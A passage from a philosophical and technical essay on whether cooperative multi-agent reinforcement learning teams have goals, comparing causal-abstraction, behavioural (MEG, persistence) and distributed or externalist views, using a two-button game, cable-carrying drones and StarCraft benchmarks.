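The starting policies can determine the selection instead. In the Morning Game, another of Lyu and colleagues' examples, one agent chooses pickles or cereal and the other chooses vodka or milk. The reward is 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for the other combinations. If both agents start by choosing at random, the average reward is 1.5 for cereal and 0.5 for pickles, and likewise 1.5 for milk and 0.5 for vodka. Both agents therefore move toward cereal with milk.

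The two-button game works the same way. When both agents start by choosing with a coin toss and mismatches earn no reward, each button's average reward is half the reward for its matching pair. Training by small uphill steps then always finds the better pair. For payoff tables of this kind, actors that start with coin tosses form one agent with their critic. This doesn't hold for all cooperative games, and the Climb Game is an exception.

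### Teams whose members no longer adapt

So far, every member has been able to adapt. Proposition 16 in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper covers members that can't. It applies to any strong abstraction that meets two conditions:

- The members' mechanisms are independent, meaning that each stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are.
- The translation never merges different values of the information on which the group's decision depends.

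Under these conditions, the group's decision in the simpler model is not a non-trivial agent. Because the abstraction is strong, every setting of the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The members follow the same rules after every such change, so they behave the same way given the same information. The translation preserves that information, so the group's behaviour is also the same in every setting.

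The result would be false without the condition about merging. For example, a member might press 1 when a lamp is red and 0 when it is orange, and a modeller might merge the two colours into "warm". If the lamp is red 90% of the time, the member presses 1 in 90% of warm rounds. If someone changes the lamp so that it is red only 10% of the time, this falls to 10%. In the simpler model, the member seems to have changed its policy in response to the new lamp, although its rule is the same.

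Jørgensen and colleagues do not apply Proposition 16 to frozen policies, but it seems to fit them well. Each member of the trained two-button pair presses 1 regardless of the payoff table or its partner's policy. There are no observations to merge, so both conditions hold, and no strong abstraction can make the pair a non-trivial agent. The drones' policies are more complicated because they respond to the load, but their rules are just as fixed. Under the stated conditions, the proposition extends Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about frozen policies to teams, since combining fixed rules does not produce a team that adapts.

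This conclusion may not hold for a team with memory. The pair described earlier tries each button once, compares the payoffs and then presses the better button for the rest of the 100 rounds. If the modeller treats the pair's complete rule as the mechanism, the mechanism never changes, so Proposition 16 applies. If the modeller instead treats the pair's behaviour from the third round on as the mechanism, it responds to the payoff table, so the proposition doesn't apply. As long as mismatches have a lower payoff than the better matching pair of buttons, the team then passes the test as one agent, because it presses the buttons a single agent would have chosen.

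### Measuring degrees of collective agency

Few real groups will behave exactly like a single agent, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely groups approximate one. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, where each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from total world pollution. The researchers changed how much individual citizens value pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting equilibrium among all the citizens.

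The simpler model has five agents, one for each country, with utilities of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, using 1,000 sets of changes. The table shows the error summed over the five countries and averaged over 500 new sets. It compares this with a baseline that always predicts pollution will stay at its level before the changes.

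| Voting rule | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the constant prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens an incentive to report their preferences honestly, and each country chooses the pollution level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. This total has the same form as the utility in the simpler model, so each country is exactly one agent. The remaining error must come from estimating the translation, so even a perfect collective agent scores only 95.0% here.

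Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. After each draw, the country acts exactly like an agent with that citizen's utility, but the simpler model can't predict who will be chosen. Jørgensen and colleagues take the high error as a sign that a translation is hard to learn for this rule, but the error may reflect this randomness more than a lack of agency.

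The good results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The network supplies one adjustable number per country, and in the simpler model's equations, these five numbers can make any five pollution levels an equilibrium. In principle, the five-agent model could therefore fit any non-random voting rule, even one with irrational results. A more informative comparison would be with a network that predicts pollution directly, without treating countries as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it illustrates how to measure collective agency by degrees, but the percentages shouldn't be read as amounts of agency.

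A similar measurement is possible for training in the two-button game. Suppose both agents start with a 0.2 probability of pressing 1, both pressing 0 has a payoff of 1, and the experimenter draws the payoff for both pressing 1 uniformly between 0 and 5. A one-agent model predicts that the team will end up pressing 1 whenever this payoff is above 1, but the team does so only when it is above 4. The prediction is right for 40% of draws. If the experimenter instead draws payoffs between 0 and 10, it is right for 70%, although the team is the same. A report of the degree of collective agency therefore has to include the range of changes used to measure it.

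### How far the modeller's choices decide the verdict

Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe equilibria and not the learning that leads to them. The advantage is that the test applies whatever algorithm the agents use. But agents that learn at the same time may cycle without settling, and the models don't capture that. They also don't show which of several equilibria a team will reach, and that is what matters for the two-button team.

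For agents that are only roughly rational, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest a looser rationality relation, such as one that accepts any local optimum. This can change whether a team counts as a single agent. For example, a two-button team that starts at 0.2 reliably ends up with both agents pressing 0, which is a local optimum. The team and its training process together fail the test for a single agent that finds the highest reward, but pass the test for one that finds a local optimum. The looser description can still be useful if the modeller chooses it before seeing the results, because a relation chosen to accept whatever the team does would count every team as an agent.

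The choice of translation matters even more. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there are no limits on the translation, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, language models with random, untrained weights could not complete a sentence with the right name, yet a flexible enough translation matched them perfectly to an algorithm for that task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the same problem and the option of allowing only translations that use "natural" variables, which might rule out some contrived cases.

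These results are about neural networks, but a similar worry applies to groups of agents. Jørgensen and colleagues place almost no general limits on how changes are translated, because they think any further limits should depend on the context. This does little harm in their actor-critic and two-button examples, since the translations leave every action and reward unchanged. The learned translation in the voting simulation is much more flexible, so the simpler model could fit almost anything.

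Even a simple translation can change the verdict on the two-button pair. Suppose a modeller records only whether the buttons match and whether the team gets paid at all. The pair's two solutions then become the same outcome, a paid match. A single agent that wants to get paid would also choose to match. If only mismatches pay, two best-responders end up with a mismatch, and so does the single agent. For these two kinds of payoff table, the simpler model is a strong abstraction, and its agent is non-trivial because its choice changes with the payoffs.

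Two best-responders are one agent if the goal is to get any reward, but not if the goal is to get the highest reward. Both verdicts are correct, because each follows from a different description of the same game. The first description is less precise, since it doesn't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 2. A designer who wants the team to get 2 needs the second description, under which the pair is not one agent.

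## The view that the goal belongs to the team's joint behaviour

A frozen team without memory generally fails the causal one-agent test because its policy never changes, but it can still appear to pursue an outcome. Someone watching the three drones carry a load can predict where it will end up by assuming that the team wants it at the target. This works just as well if the observer knows nothing about how the drones learned. On the behavioural view, a team has a goal if treating it as pursuing that goal predicts its joint actions better than rival explanations do.

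The view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them, as people do when they expect a chess program to protect its queen. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, summarize Dennett's position as the claim that we may attribute mental states such as goals to a system when this is useful for predicting what it does. For a CTDE team, the argument runs as follows:

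1. The assumption that the team is pursuing a certain outcome predicts its members' joint actions.
2. It predicts them better than the alternatives do, such as random choice, a fixed routine, or members with separate goals.
3. A system has whatever goal best predicts its behaviour in this way.
4. The team therefore has that outcome as its goal.

Most of the philosophical disagreement is about step 3, but step 2 is the one a particular team can fail to meet. Training is not part of the argument, so the conclusion is the same for the trained, hand-written and random pairs that always press 1.

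### A richer standard for group agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a more demanding theory of group agency. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports List's definition of an agent, which builds on that theory. Under this definition, an agent has representations of how things are, representations of how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its environment based on both. List thinks that firms, courts and states can meet this definition, and that they really are agents, because social scientists cannot otherwise make sense of their behaviour.

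The drones clearly have the capacity to act. They also have something like the first kind of state, since each one receives the load's position. For the second kind, each drone receives the target's position relative to the load. This input specifies how things should be, and if an operator moves the target, the drones take the load somewhere else. The two-button pair has neither kind of state, because it has no inputs and its actors store only a probability of pressing 1.

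It is harder to show that such states belong to the team and not just to its members. In the tiger problem, suppose each agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Each observation alone makes it 85% likely that the tiger is behind the left door. The two together make it 97% likely, but no part of the team combines them, so the team has evidence it cannot act on.

A firm combines what its members know. According to Fourie, the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organization chart and decision rules, that turns the acts of individuals into a corporate decision. A CTDE team has no such structure at execution. Training coordinates the members' policies, but afterwards the members affect each other only through the world or through whatever messages the task allows.

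Manuel Velasquez, criticising French, argued that groups have only "as-if" intentions, whereas people have real ones because they have conscious minds. This is a serious objection to treating a firm as an agent in the same sense as its employees. But it does little to support attributing goals to individual drones rather than to their team, since there is no obvious reason to think that a single drone's network is conscious either.

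### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

To compare explanations by how well they predict, we need a way to turn a goal into a prediction. MacDermott and colleagues provide one, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how well the assumption that a system is pursuing a given utility function U predicts the system's actions, compared with random guessing. The calculation has four steps:

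1. List every level of average utility that some policy could achieve.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that achieves it. Together, these policies represent pursuit of U with every degree of competence, and they assume as little else as possible.
3. Choose the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.
4. Subtract the score of a uniformly random guess.

For a single decision with k options, this gives

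MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ log₂ π*(a | o) − log₂(1/k) ]

π is the system's real policy, a is its action, o is what it observes, and the maximum is over the policies π* from step 2. Logarithms are to base 2, so the result is in bits, though MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. For a single decision, each π* assigns each action a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain.

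In their example, a mouse observes whether some cheese is to its left or right and then moves left or right. If it always moves toward the cheese, it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way choice. If it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.28 bits. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect.

### The two-button team in bits

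The figures for the two-button game are a new calculation from MacDermott and colleagues' definition, because their paper does not discuss the game. The calculation treats the team as a single decision-maker with four options, one for each pair of buttons, and uses the team's payoff as the utility.

A team that always presses 1 always gets the highest payoff. As β grows, the predicted probability of this pair of actions approaches 1, compared with one quarter under random guessing. The score is the maximum, log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

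For a team that always presses 0, write x = e^β. The predicted probability that both press 0 is then

x / (x² + x + 2)

which is highest at x = √2, where it equals 0.261. That is barely better than the 0.25 of a random guess, so the score is log₂(4 × 0.261), or about 0.06 bits. The same prediction gives both pressing 1 a probability of 0.37. In other words, if all we know about a team is that it pursues the payoff and averages only 1, we should still expect it to press 1 together more often than 0 together.

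The members score differently. In the team that always presses 0, each agent's choice is the best reply to its partner's, so each scores the full 1 bit.

| What the calculation scores | Both always press 1 | Both always press 0 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, given agent 2's fixed button | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Agent 2, given agent 1's fixed button | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The team, as one four-way choice | 2 bits | 0.06 bits | 2 bits |

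Both members can therefore be fully directed at the team's payoff while the team barely is. The reverse can't happen here, because a team that always picks the best pair also has members that each pick the best button given the other's. (The four-way choice matters. A model with two separate decisions would compare the team with members that randomize independently, and the 0.06 would change.)

A rival to the team-goal explanation is that each member makes the best reply to the other. This allows both matching pairs, so an observer who gives each pair a probability of one half gains 1 bit over random guessing, whichever pair the team plays. The team-goal explanation gains 2 bits for the team that presses 1, but it does much worse than the rival for the team stuck on 0. On the behavioural view, then, only the first team is a candidate for having a high team payoff as its goal.

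Even for that team the case is incomplete, because the explanation "it always presses 1, whatever happens" also scores 2 bits. Watching the unchanged game for longer cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

A common objection is that goals are too easy to attribute, because an observer who chooses the utility after watching the team can always find one that fits. The team stuck on 0 scores only 0.06 bits for the designer's payoff, but it scores 1 bit for the goal "press matching buttons" and 2 bits for the goal "receive a payoff of exactly 1", because only one pair of buttons leads to that payoff.

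MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the observer may use any utility function. Their remedy is to specify in advance which variables the utility may depend on, and to leave out the system's own actions. This works reasonably well for the drones. Many combinations of thrust keep the load at the target, and many more do not, so "the team keeps the load at the target" rules out a lot of behaviour without listing the thrusts. It doesn't help in the two-button game, where the payoff almost reveals which buttons the agents pressed.

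An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the same problem in a larger setting. An agent crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge, to reach a goal region. The researchers enlarged the region from one square to four and measured how goal-directed the best policy was at each size. The score for the real reward fell as the region grew, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

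MEG gives the same score to a policy that reliably gets the worst outcome as to one that reliably gets the best, because both are equally predictable. A two-button team that always mismatches scores 1 bit for the payoff, far more than the team that always presses 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an optional correction that makes the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, which would give the mismatching team −1 bit.

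These problems restrict goal attribution without making it meaningless. The designer's payoff is a fair hypothesis to test because it was available before anyone watched the team. A goal that an observer constructs afterwards needs to predict behaviour the observer hasn't already seen.

### Persistence and plasticity

An observer can get new predictions by disturbing the system. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned the two parts of Ernest Nagel's standard for goal-directedness into measurements. Persistence is the tendency to return to course after a disturbance, as when a homing torpedo swerves toward noisy whales and then turns back to its target. Plasticity is the ability to reach the goal from different starting points.

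They calculate persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the fraction that would do so by chance. If 80 of a load's 100 recorded movements bring it closer to the target, and half would have done so by chance, P is 0.6. For plasticity, they plot the length of the path against the starting distance and take one divided by the slope of the line. If each extra metre of starting distance adds 1.25 metres to the path, plasticity is 0.8. A system that always heads straight for its goal scores 1 on both.

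A system that zigzags constantly but nearly always gets a little closer has high persistence and low plasticity. Neither measure has a cut-off above which a system counts as goal-directed. Lee and McShea found a persistence of only about 0.04 for *E. coli* bacteria swimming toward a chemical attractant, which means about 52% of their half-second movements went toward the attractant.

This standard is useful for teams because it applies to the outcome and not to any one member. In the drone example, the load is what moves toward the goal. The two drones that compensated for their hacked teammate showed persistence in this sense, although Zeng and colleagues did not calculate P.

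Persistence isn't enough for having a goal, however. Suppose the two-button pair plays many rounds and an experimenter forces agent 1 to press 0 in one of them. In the next round both agents press 1 again, so the team returns to the best outcome after every disturbance, even though neither agent responds to anything. A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after it is pushed. Lee and McShea explain that Nagel excluded the ball by also requiring that a system's parts respond to changes in each other in a way that corrects the deviation. The two-button pair doesn't meet this condition, but the drones plausibly do, because each one responds to what the others do to the load.

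### Teams that win without observing anything

A fixed routine can also win a complicated battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this on the original StarCraft benchmark, which researchers had long used to compare CTDE methods. They trained some teams normally. In others, each member received only its own label and the current time step, so it could learn what to do at each moment but couldn't react to an enemy or an ally. The training algorithm still had access to the full state of the battle in both cases.

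On several maps, the restricted MAPPO teams won as often as the normal ones. One of these was 2s3z, in which two long-range and three short-range units face an identical enemy team. On other maps the normal teams did much better, but the restricted teams still won many battles. Ellis and colleagues also trained restricted QMIX teams on the maps that restricted MAPPO had not fully solved. At least one of the two methods produced a good restricted team on all but four of the benchmark's 14 maps.

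This is because the original benchmark always starts the same units in the same places, and little in the battle is random. If nothing is random, there is always a best team policy that depends only on the time step and each member's label. In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues hid every feature of the battle and used only the time step to predict the team value that a trained QMIX network had computed. The typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%.

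On maps like 2s3z, a high win rate is no evidence that a normally trained team uses its observations. The team may be trying to defeat the enemy, but a serious alternative explanation is that it repeats a memorized sequence. These results don't prove that normally trained teams ignore their observations.

Ellis and colleagues then built a benchmark, SMACv2, with random units and starting positions in every battle. No restricted team learned a good policy on any of its maps, while MAPPO and QMIX teams with normal observations won often on some of them. Success on SMACv2 is therefore better evidence of a goal, because a team has to reach the same outcome from many starting points, which is close to the older meaning of plasticity.

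A harder version of the benchmark also bears on List's requirement that an agent represent its situation. In its strictest setting, only the first unit to spot an enemy can observe it, and the enemy stays invisible to the rest of the team even at close range. The team as a whole then has the information it needs to choose targets, but most members don't. In some battles against five enemies, teams of six came close to mastery when every unit could observe the enemies, but struggled to do even modestly well in the strictest setting. The units had no explicit channel for sharing what they spotted, and the teams mostly failed to develop an implicit one.

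### When a member fails

Removing a member is a more direct test of persistence, because a fixed division of labour will leave that member's work undone. Researchers have long had to handle missing members, since units often die in games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler, 2026) describes MA-POCA, a 2021 method that credits an agent's earlier decisions for rewards the team earns after the agent is gone. Several recent studies test what the remaining members do.

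Lamenza and colleagues simulated drones that fly over ground sensors to collect their data. The drones share one policy, which the researchers trained with a centralized critic on teams of one to eight drones. During testing, each drone could fail permanently at any time step, though the last one always survived. Without failures, the team collected all the data in 99.60% of missions. When each drone had a 0.2% chance of failing at each step, the figure was 99.66%, and the average mission still took about 31 seconds. Training with failures made no consistent difference.

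A chance of 0.2% per step is fairly low, but another comparison tested much heavier losses. Lamenza and colleagues trained one policy on teams of different sizes and another only on teams of five, then tested both on teams that started with five drones. The success rate of the policy trained only on teams of five fell sharply as failures became more likely. The other policy kept a high success rate even when four of the five drones failed at the first step. Both policies had the same task and reward, so the reward alone does not determine whether a team persists. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

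The drones in this study also had an advantage that real teams may lack. They shared their positions reliably, and a failed drone disappeared at once from the others' observations, so the others didn't have to detect the failure. A teammate that keeps sending wrong information is harder to handle. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026), a test for teams of language models, includes cases in which a colleague's reply concerns the wrong place or period, is true but incomplete, or never arrives. Sensors can also fail. In a multi-agent system described in *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), one agent lost its audio for half the steps of each episode, but success fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%, apparently because the system's learned world model carried its earlier estimates forward.

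In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) disrupted StarCraft teams more severely. Their attack divides a team into two groups, hides the groups from each other, and sometimes replaces one group's actions with the actions least connected to what the other group is doing. They trained QMIX teams under this attack and compared them with ordinary QMIX teams. The table gives average win rates over five runs. "Random interference" combines noise in one unit's observations with occasional random actions.

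| Battle | Training | No interference | Random interference | Interaction-breaking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | Ordinary | 96.0% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| 3m | Under attack | 98.6% | 62.3% | 78.3% |
| 3s_vs_3z | Ordinary | 99.2% | 61.2% | 6.2% |
| 3s_vs_3z | Under attack | 99.5% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| 2s3z | Ordinary | 97.6% | 75.0% | 3.1% |
| 2s3z | Under attack | 99.5% | 93.3% | 78.7% |

In undisturbed battles, the two kinds of team were hard to tell apart. Under attack, the ordinary teams almost never won, but the other teams won most of their battles, so the attack had not simply made winning impossible. The last two rows are from the map where teams could win without observing anything, which fits the suspicion that ordinary training there produces something close to a routine.

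The comparison is somewhat unfair, because one set of teams had practised against this kind of attack. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested the teams with one or two randomly chosen units disabled, which neither set had met in training. Most methods again did much worse. With one unit disabled, the teams trained under attack still won 88.4% of battles between two groups of eight marines and 88.7% on MMM, a map with a healing unit. Lee and colleagues also found that, under the attack itself, healthy marines in these teams moved forward to take over from vulnerable ones. If the attack drove the healing unit away, injured units went to it and then returned to the fight. This behaviour is easier to explain by the aim of winning than by a fixed sequence of moves.

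Training a team with constant malfunctions can make it too cautious. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, add a component called the Switcher, which learns when to make a member malfunction and which one. The Switcher is penalised for each malfunction, which discourages it from causing them all the time and teaches it to save them for the moments when they do the most damage. In a traffic simulation, it concentrated them on intersections and on the points where cars enter and leave. Mguni and colleagues report improvements in final performance of up to 116.7% on StarCraft tasks. Their proof that the method converges covers only simple ways of representing values, not deep networks.

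A team that collapses after losing a member may still have had the goal and lacked only the skill to reach it in an unfamiliar situation, as a good doubles player might lose badly alone. But on the behavioural view, the main evidence that a team has a goal is its skill at reaching the outcome by other means. A defender of the view can say that the fragile team has the goal to a lower degree, or only under the conditions in which it succeeds.

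### When the environment changes

That reply makes the verdict depend on the range of conditions, and MEG has the same limitation. If an experimenter swaps the payoffs for the two matching pairs of presses, the MEG of the frozen pair of agents that always presses 1 drops from 2 bits to 0.06, even though the agents haven't changed. In the version of the game with lamps, "press 1" and "press the lit button" both score 2 bits throughout training. After the higher payoff and the lit lamp move to button 0, "press the lit button" still scores 2 bits, but "press 1" scores only 0.06.

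MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. For example, policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, from false ones that fit only particular conditions. This would bring the behavioural view closer to the causal one. The frozen drones could still pass such a test for changes they can observe, such as a moved target or a displaced load, but not for a change in the reward, which they never receive.

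Nobody can test a team in every possible situation, so an observer has to guess how it will behave in the untested ones. Knowing how its networks work inside may help with that guess, though it would not improve our predictions if we already knew how the team would behave in every situation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* contrasts the behavioural approach with one that examines how a system represents and uses its goal. Finding such a representation would give researchers a reason to expect the same goal in new situations. MacDermott and colleagues agree that this could be an advantage, but consider the methods too immature to replace behavioural tests for now. In a CTDE team, researchers would also have to look for the goal across several networks, each of which may contain only the part its own member needs.

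## The view that the goal has no single place

If each network contains only what its own member needs, there may be no one thing that has the team's goal. People who deny that the goal has a single place may mean that several parts of the system have it jointly, that its location depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary, or that the team's direction comes from something larger around it.

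### Several parts sharing the work

A person who wants to catch a train knows what counts as success, changes plans that don't work, and walks to the station. In the two-button game, different parts do these jobs. The payoff table gives the highest payoff when both agents press 1, the update rule changes p and q, and the frozen agents press the buttons. By the time they act, the update rule has stopped and they have no access to the table.

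Human teams also divide work in this way. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied the navigation team of a US Navy ship and treated the whole team as one computational system. According to Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, up to ten people worked out the ship's position as it passed through San Diego harbour, usually once every three minutes:

1. Two operators, one on each side of the ship, sighted three landmarks and read the bearing of each from a scale.
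2. They reported the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud.
3. A plotter drew each bearing as a line on a chart. The three lines formed a small triangle, which gave the ship's position.
4. The navigator and an assistant supervised the work, interpreted the charts and logs, and gave orders to the helmsman.

Nobody was aware of everything in this process at any one moment. Seifert and Hutchins add in *Learning from Error* that a bearing may be only three digits to the operator who reads it. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction. The operator is therefore a little like a two-button agent, whose output serves a result that the agent doesn't need to represent.

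But a crew has ways of checking its work that most CTDE teams lack. Seifert and Hutchins observed teams on several ships and found surprisingly many errors, nearly all of which the teams caught themselves. Sailors start with the simplest jobs and move up, so the plotter has usually taken bearings before. A wrong bearing also makes the triangle larger. Some ships have an evaluator, who checks the quality of the result but does none of the calculations. The closest equivalent in CTDE is the critic, which engineers discard after training.

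The ship's crew is good evidence that a group can reach an outcome without any member doing or following all the work. But the crew members presumably know that the ship is supposed to get through the harbour safely, so their case is weaker evidence that a group can have a goal that none of its members has.

A closer parallel comes from *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, in which Hutchins (1991) describes a ship that lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering a harbour. After some chaos, the team settled into a new division of labour, much of which came from individuals adjusting to what looked like local demands. Hutchins argues that the organization found this solution before any of its members did.

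CTDE with local critics works similarly. Each agent adjusts to its own average reward, and the pair arrives at a joint solution that neither agent represents. But local adjustment doesn't necessarily lead to the best joint solution. The crew's solution was the kind a good designer might have chosen, whereas a two-button team that starts at p = q = 0.2 ends up with the worse of its two solutions.

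### Where an observer draws the boundary

Hutchins extended the thinking system from the individual to the team. Bruno Latour, another contributor to the symposium, objects that Hutchins should have extended it further. Hutchins treats the landmarks as part of the outside world, but Latour points out that nautical engineers and cartographers put some of them there because of the map. So the navigation system could include the landmarks and the people who placed them.

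Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any judgement about a system's agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from a common definition, under which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue it. To apply the definition, an observer needs a "reference frame" made up of four commitments:

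- **A boundary.** If someone is using a stick to feel their way, the stick could be part of the person or part of the environment.
- **A set of causal variables.** These determine whether the system counts as the source of its actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down is not the source of its fall, but an observer who leaves out the ball might think it is.
- **A principle for recognizing meaningful goals.** Without one, a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
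- **A standard for adaptation.** A fixed policy is adaptive if it only has to give different outputs for different inputs. It is not adaptive if the policy itself has to change.

The boundary alone can change which behaviour is best. At p = q = 0.2, if the observer draws it around agent 1 and treats agent 2 as part of the environment, agent 1 should press 0, because agent 2 usually does. If the boundary surrounds both agents, both should press 1. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Jiang that the optimal policy can depend on the boundary in this way.

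They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but it doesn't follow that every choice is equally good. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but it has a definite value in each case. Some verdicts also stay the same across frames. The frozen two-button pair, which has no inputs, isn't adaptive under either the looser or the stricter standard, while the frozen drones are adaptive only under the looser one.

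A practical question often determines the frame. An operator who asks what the drones will do if one fails has already drawn the boundary around the deployed drones, leaving out the simulator. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame in general, although they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. They also say that their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof.

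Frame-dependence is therefore a modest version of the no-single-place view. It allows the members, the training process and the team each to have a goal, relative to different frames. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a more radical possibility. Some writers have argued that individual minds also consist of smaller agents. If so, no level would be privileged, even for a single person.

### Direction from a larger structure

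Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, argue that direction always comes from outside the thing that has it. When a current pushes a homing torpedo off course, the torpedo returns because it is moving through the sound of the target ship. Its electronics supply the essential mechanism for following the sound, but they contain no information about where the ship is. Babcock and McShea call the surrounding sound a "field", meaning a physical structure that is larger than the things inside it and can direct them.

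Young sunflowers follow the same pattern. They have an internal daily rhythm and turn from east to west during the day, but they stop turning in a greenhouse with a fixed light. *Field goals*, a conference abstract, applies the theory to an autonomous car guided to a waypoint by satellite signals. The cable-carrying drones also fit the theory, because information about the load and the target comes from outside and the networks turn it into thrust.

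Fields can guide something at several levels at once. In an embryo, chemical gradients guide the cells over hours or days, while natural selection shapes the genes and the gradients over many generations. By analogy, the reward and the simulator guided the drones' policies during training, and the target's position guides the drones in flight. An externalist can therefore accept much of the training view without treating training as the only source of direction.

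To argue that guidance can't come from inside, Babcock and McShea imagine self-driving cars with no GPS or road map. Every turn for every possible trip would have to be programmed in advance. They consider this a terrible design, and for varied trips it is. But the StarCraft teams that won without observing the battle used something close to it, which worked until the starting positions varied. External guidance seems necessary only when conditions change.

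The theory is less able to explain why a signal attracts one thing and repels another. A second set of drones, trained to carry the load away from the target, could receive the same inputs as the first. Babcock and McShea discuss an organism that moves toward light at one stage of its life and away from it at another, because a gene switches. They count this as two goal-directed systems, one in which the light directs the movement and another in which some larger structure in the organism probably directs the gene.

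In the same way, an externalist could say that training set the drones' weights and that the target directs their flight. But training is over by the time the drones take off, and from then on only the weights make the target something to approach rather than avoid. Babcock and McShea grant that genes are "difference makers", since they mostly determine whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat, but deny that genes guide its development. I am not convinced that this difference should count for so little when the question is about goals.

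### A coordinator that nobody has to build

The goal might also be in several places, with the same content in each. A construction from control theory makes this idea precise. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) turns the problem of controlling a team into an equivalent problem for an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the members know in common. The coordinator gives each member a "prescription", a rule that maps the member's private information to an action. It can't choose the actions directly because the best action may depend on something that one member has observed privately.

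*Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) describes what the coordinator knows at step t as a probability distribution:

b(t) = P( x(t), m₁(t), …, mₙ(t) | γ(1), z(2), γ(2), …, γ(t − 1), z(t) )

Here x is the hidden state, mᵢ is member i's private memory, γ is the set of prescriptions at each step, and z is the new information that all members receive. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists earlier variants of the method for teams that share information after a delay or at regular intervals.

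A modified two-button game shows how one step works. Agent 1's button 1 is broken with probability 0.3, and only agent 1 can see whether it works. If agent 1 presses the broken button, the team earns 0. The agents play two rounds with the same buttons, and both see the payoff after the first round.

1. The coordinator starts from the common information that the button works with probability 0.7.
2. It compares the possible prescriptions. Agent 1 has four possible rules and agent 2 has two, which makes eight pairs. If both agents always press 0, they earn 1. If agent 2 presses 1 and agent 1 presses 1 only when its button works, they earn 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average. No other pair of rules does better, either in this round or over both rounds.
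3. Each agent applies its own prescription. Agent 1 uses what it has seen, which the coordinator doesn't know.
4. Both agents see the payoff, and the coordinator updates its probabilities. A payoff of 2 means that the button works, so both agents press 1 again. A payoff of 0 means that it is broken, so both switch to 0.

The pair earns 3.1 on average over the two rounds. Agent 2 can infer from a payoff of 0 that the button is broken, but only because it knows which rule agent 1 was following.

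The agents don't need an actual coordinator, because the coordinator's calculation uses only common information. Each agent can do the calculation itself and get the same prescriptions, provided that both agents break ties in the same way. Each agent would then have the payoff table and a method for maximizing the team's payoff, so the goal would have no single place only in the sense that each agent has a complete copy of it.

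Learned policies usually don't work like this. An actor in the original two-button game stores p but not the payoff table or any method for using it. The actor has its share of an answer, which may differ from the coordinator's. The members may also have too little information in common. In the tiger problem, each agent hears the tiger privately, so the coordinator learns nothing during the episode and has to choose complete plans in advance, as an off-line planner does.

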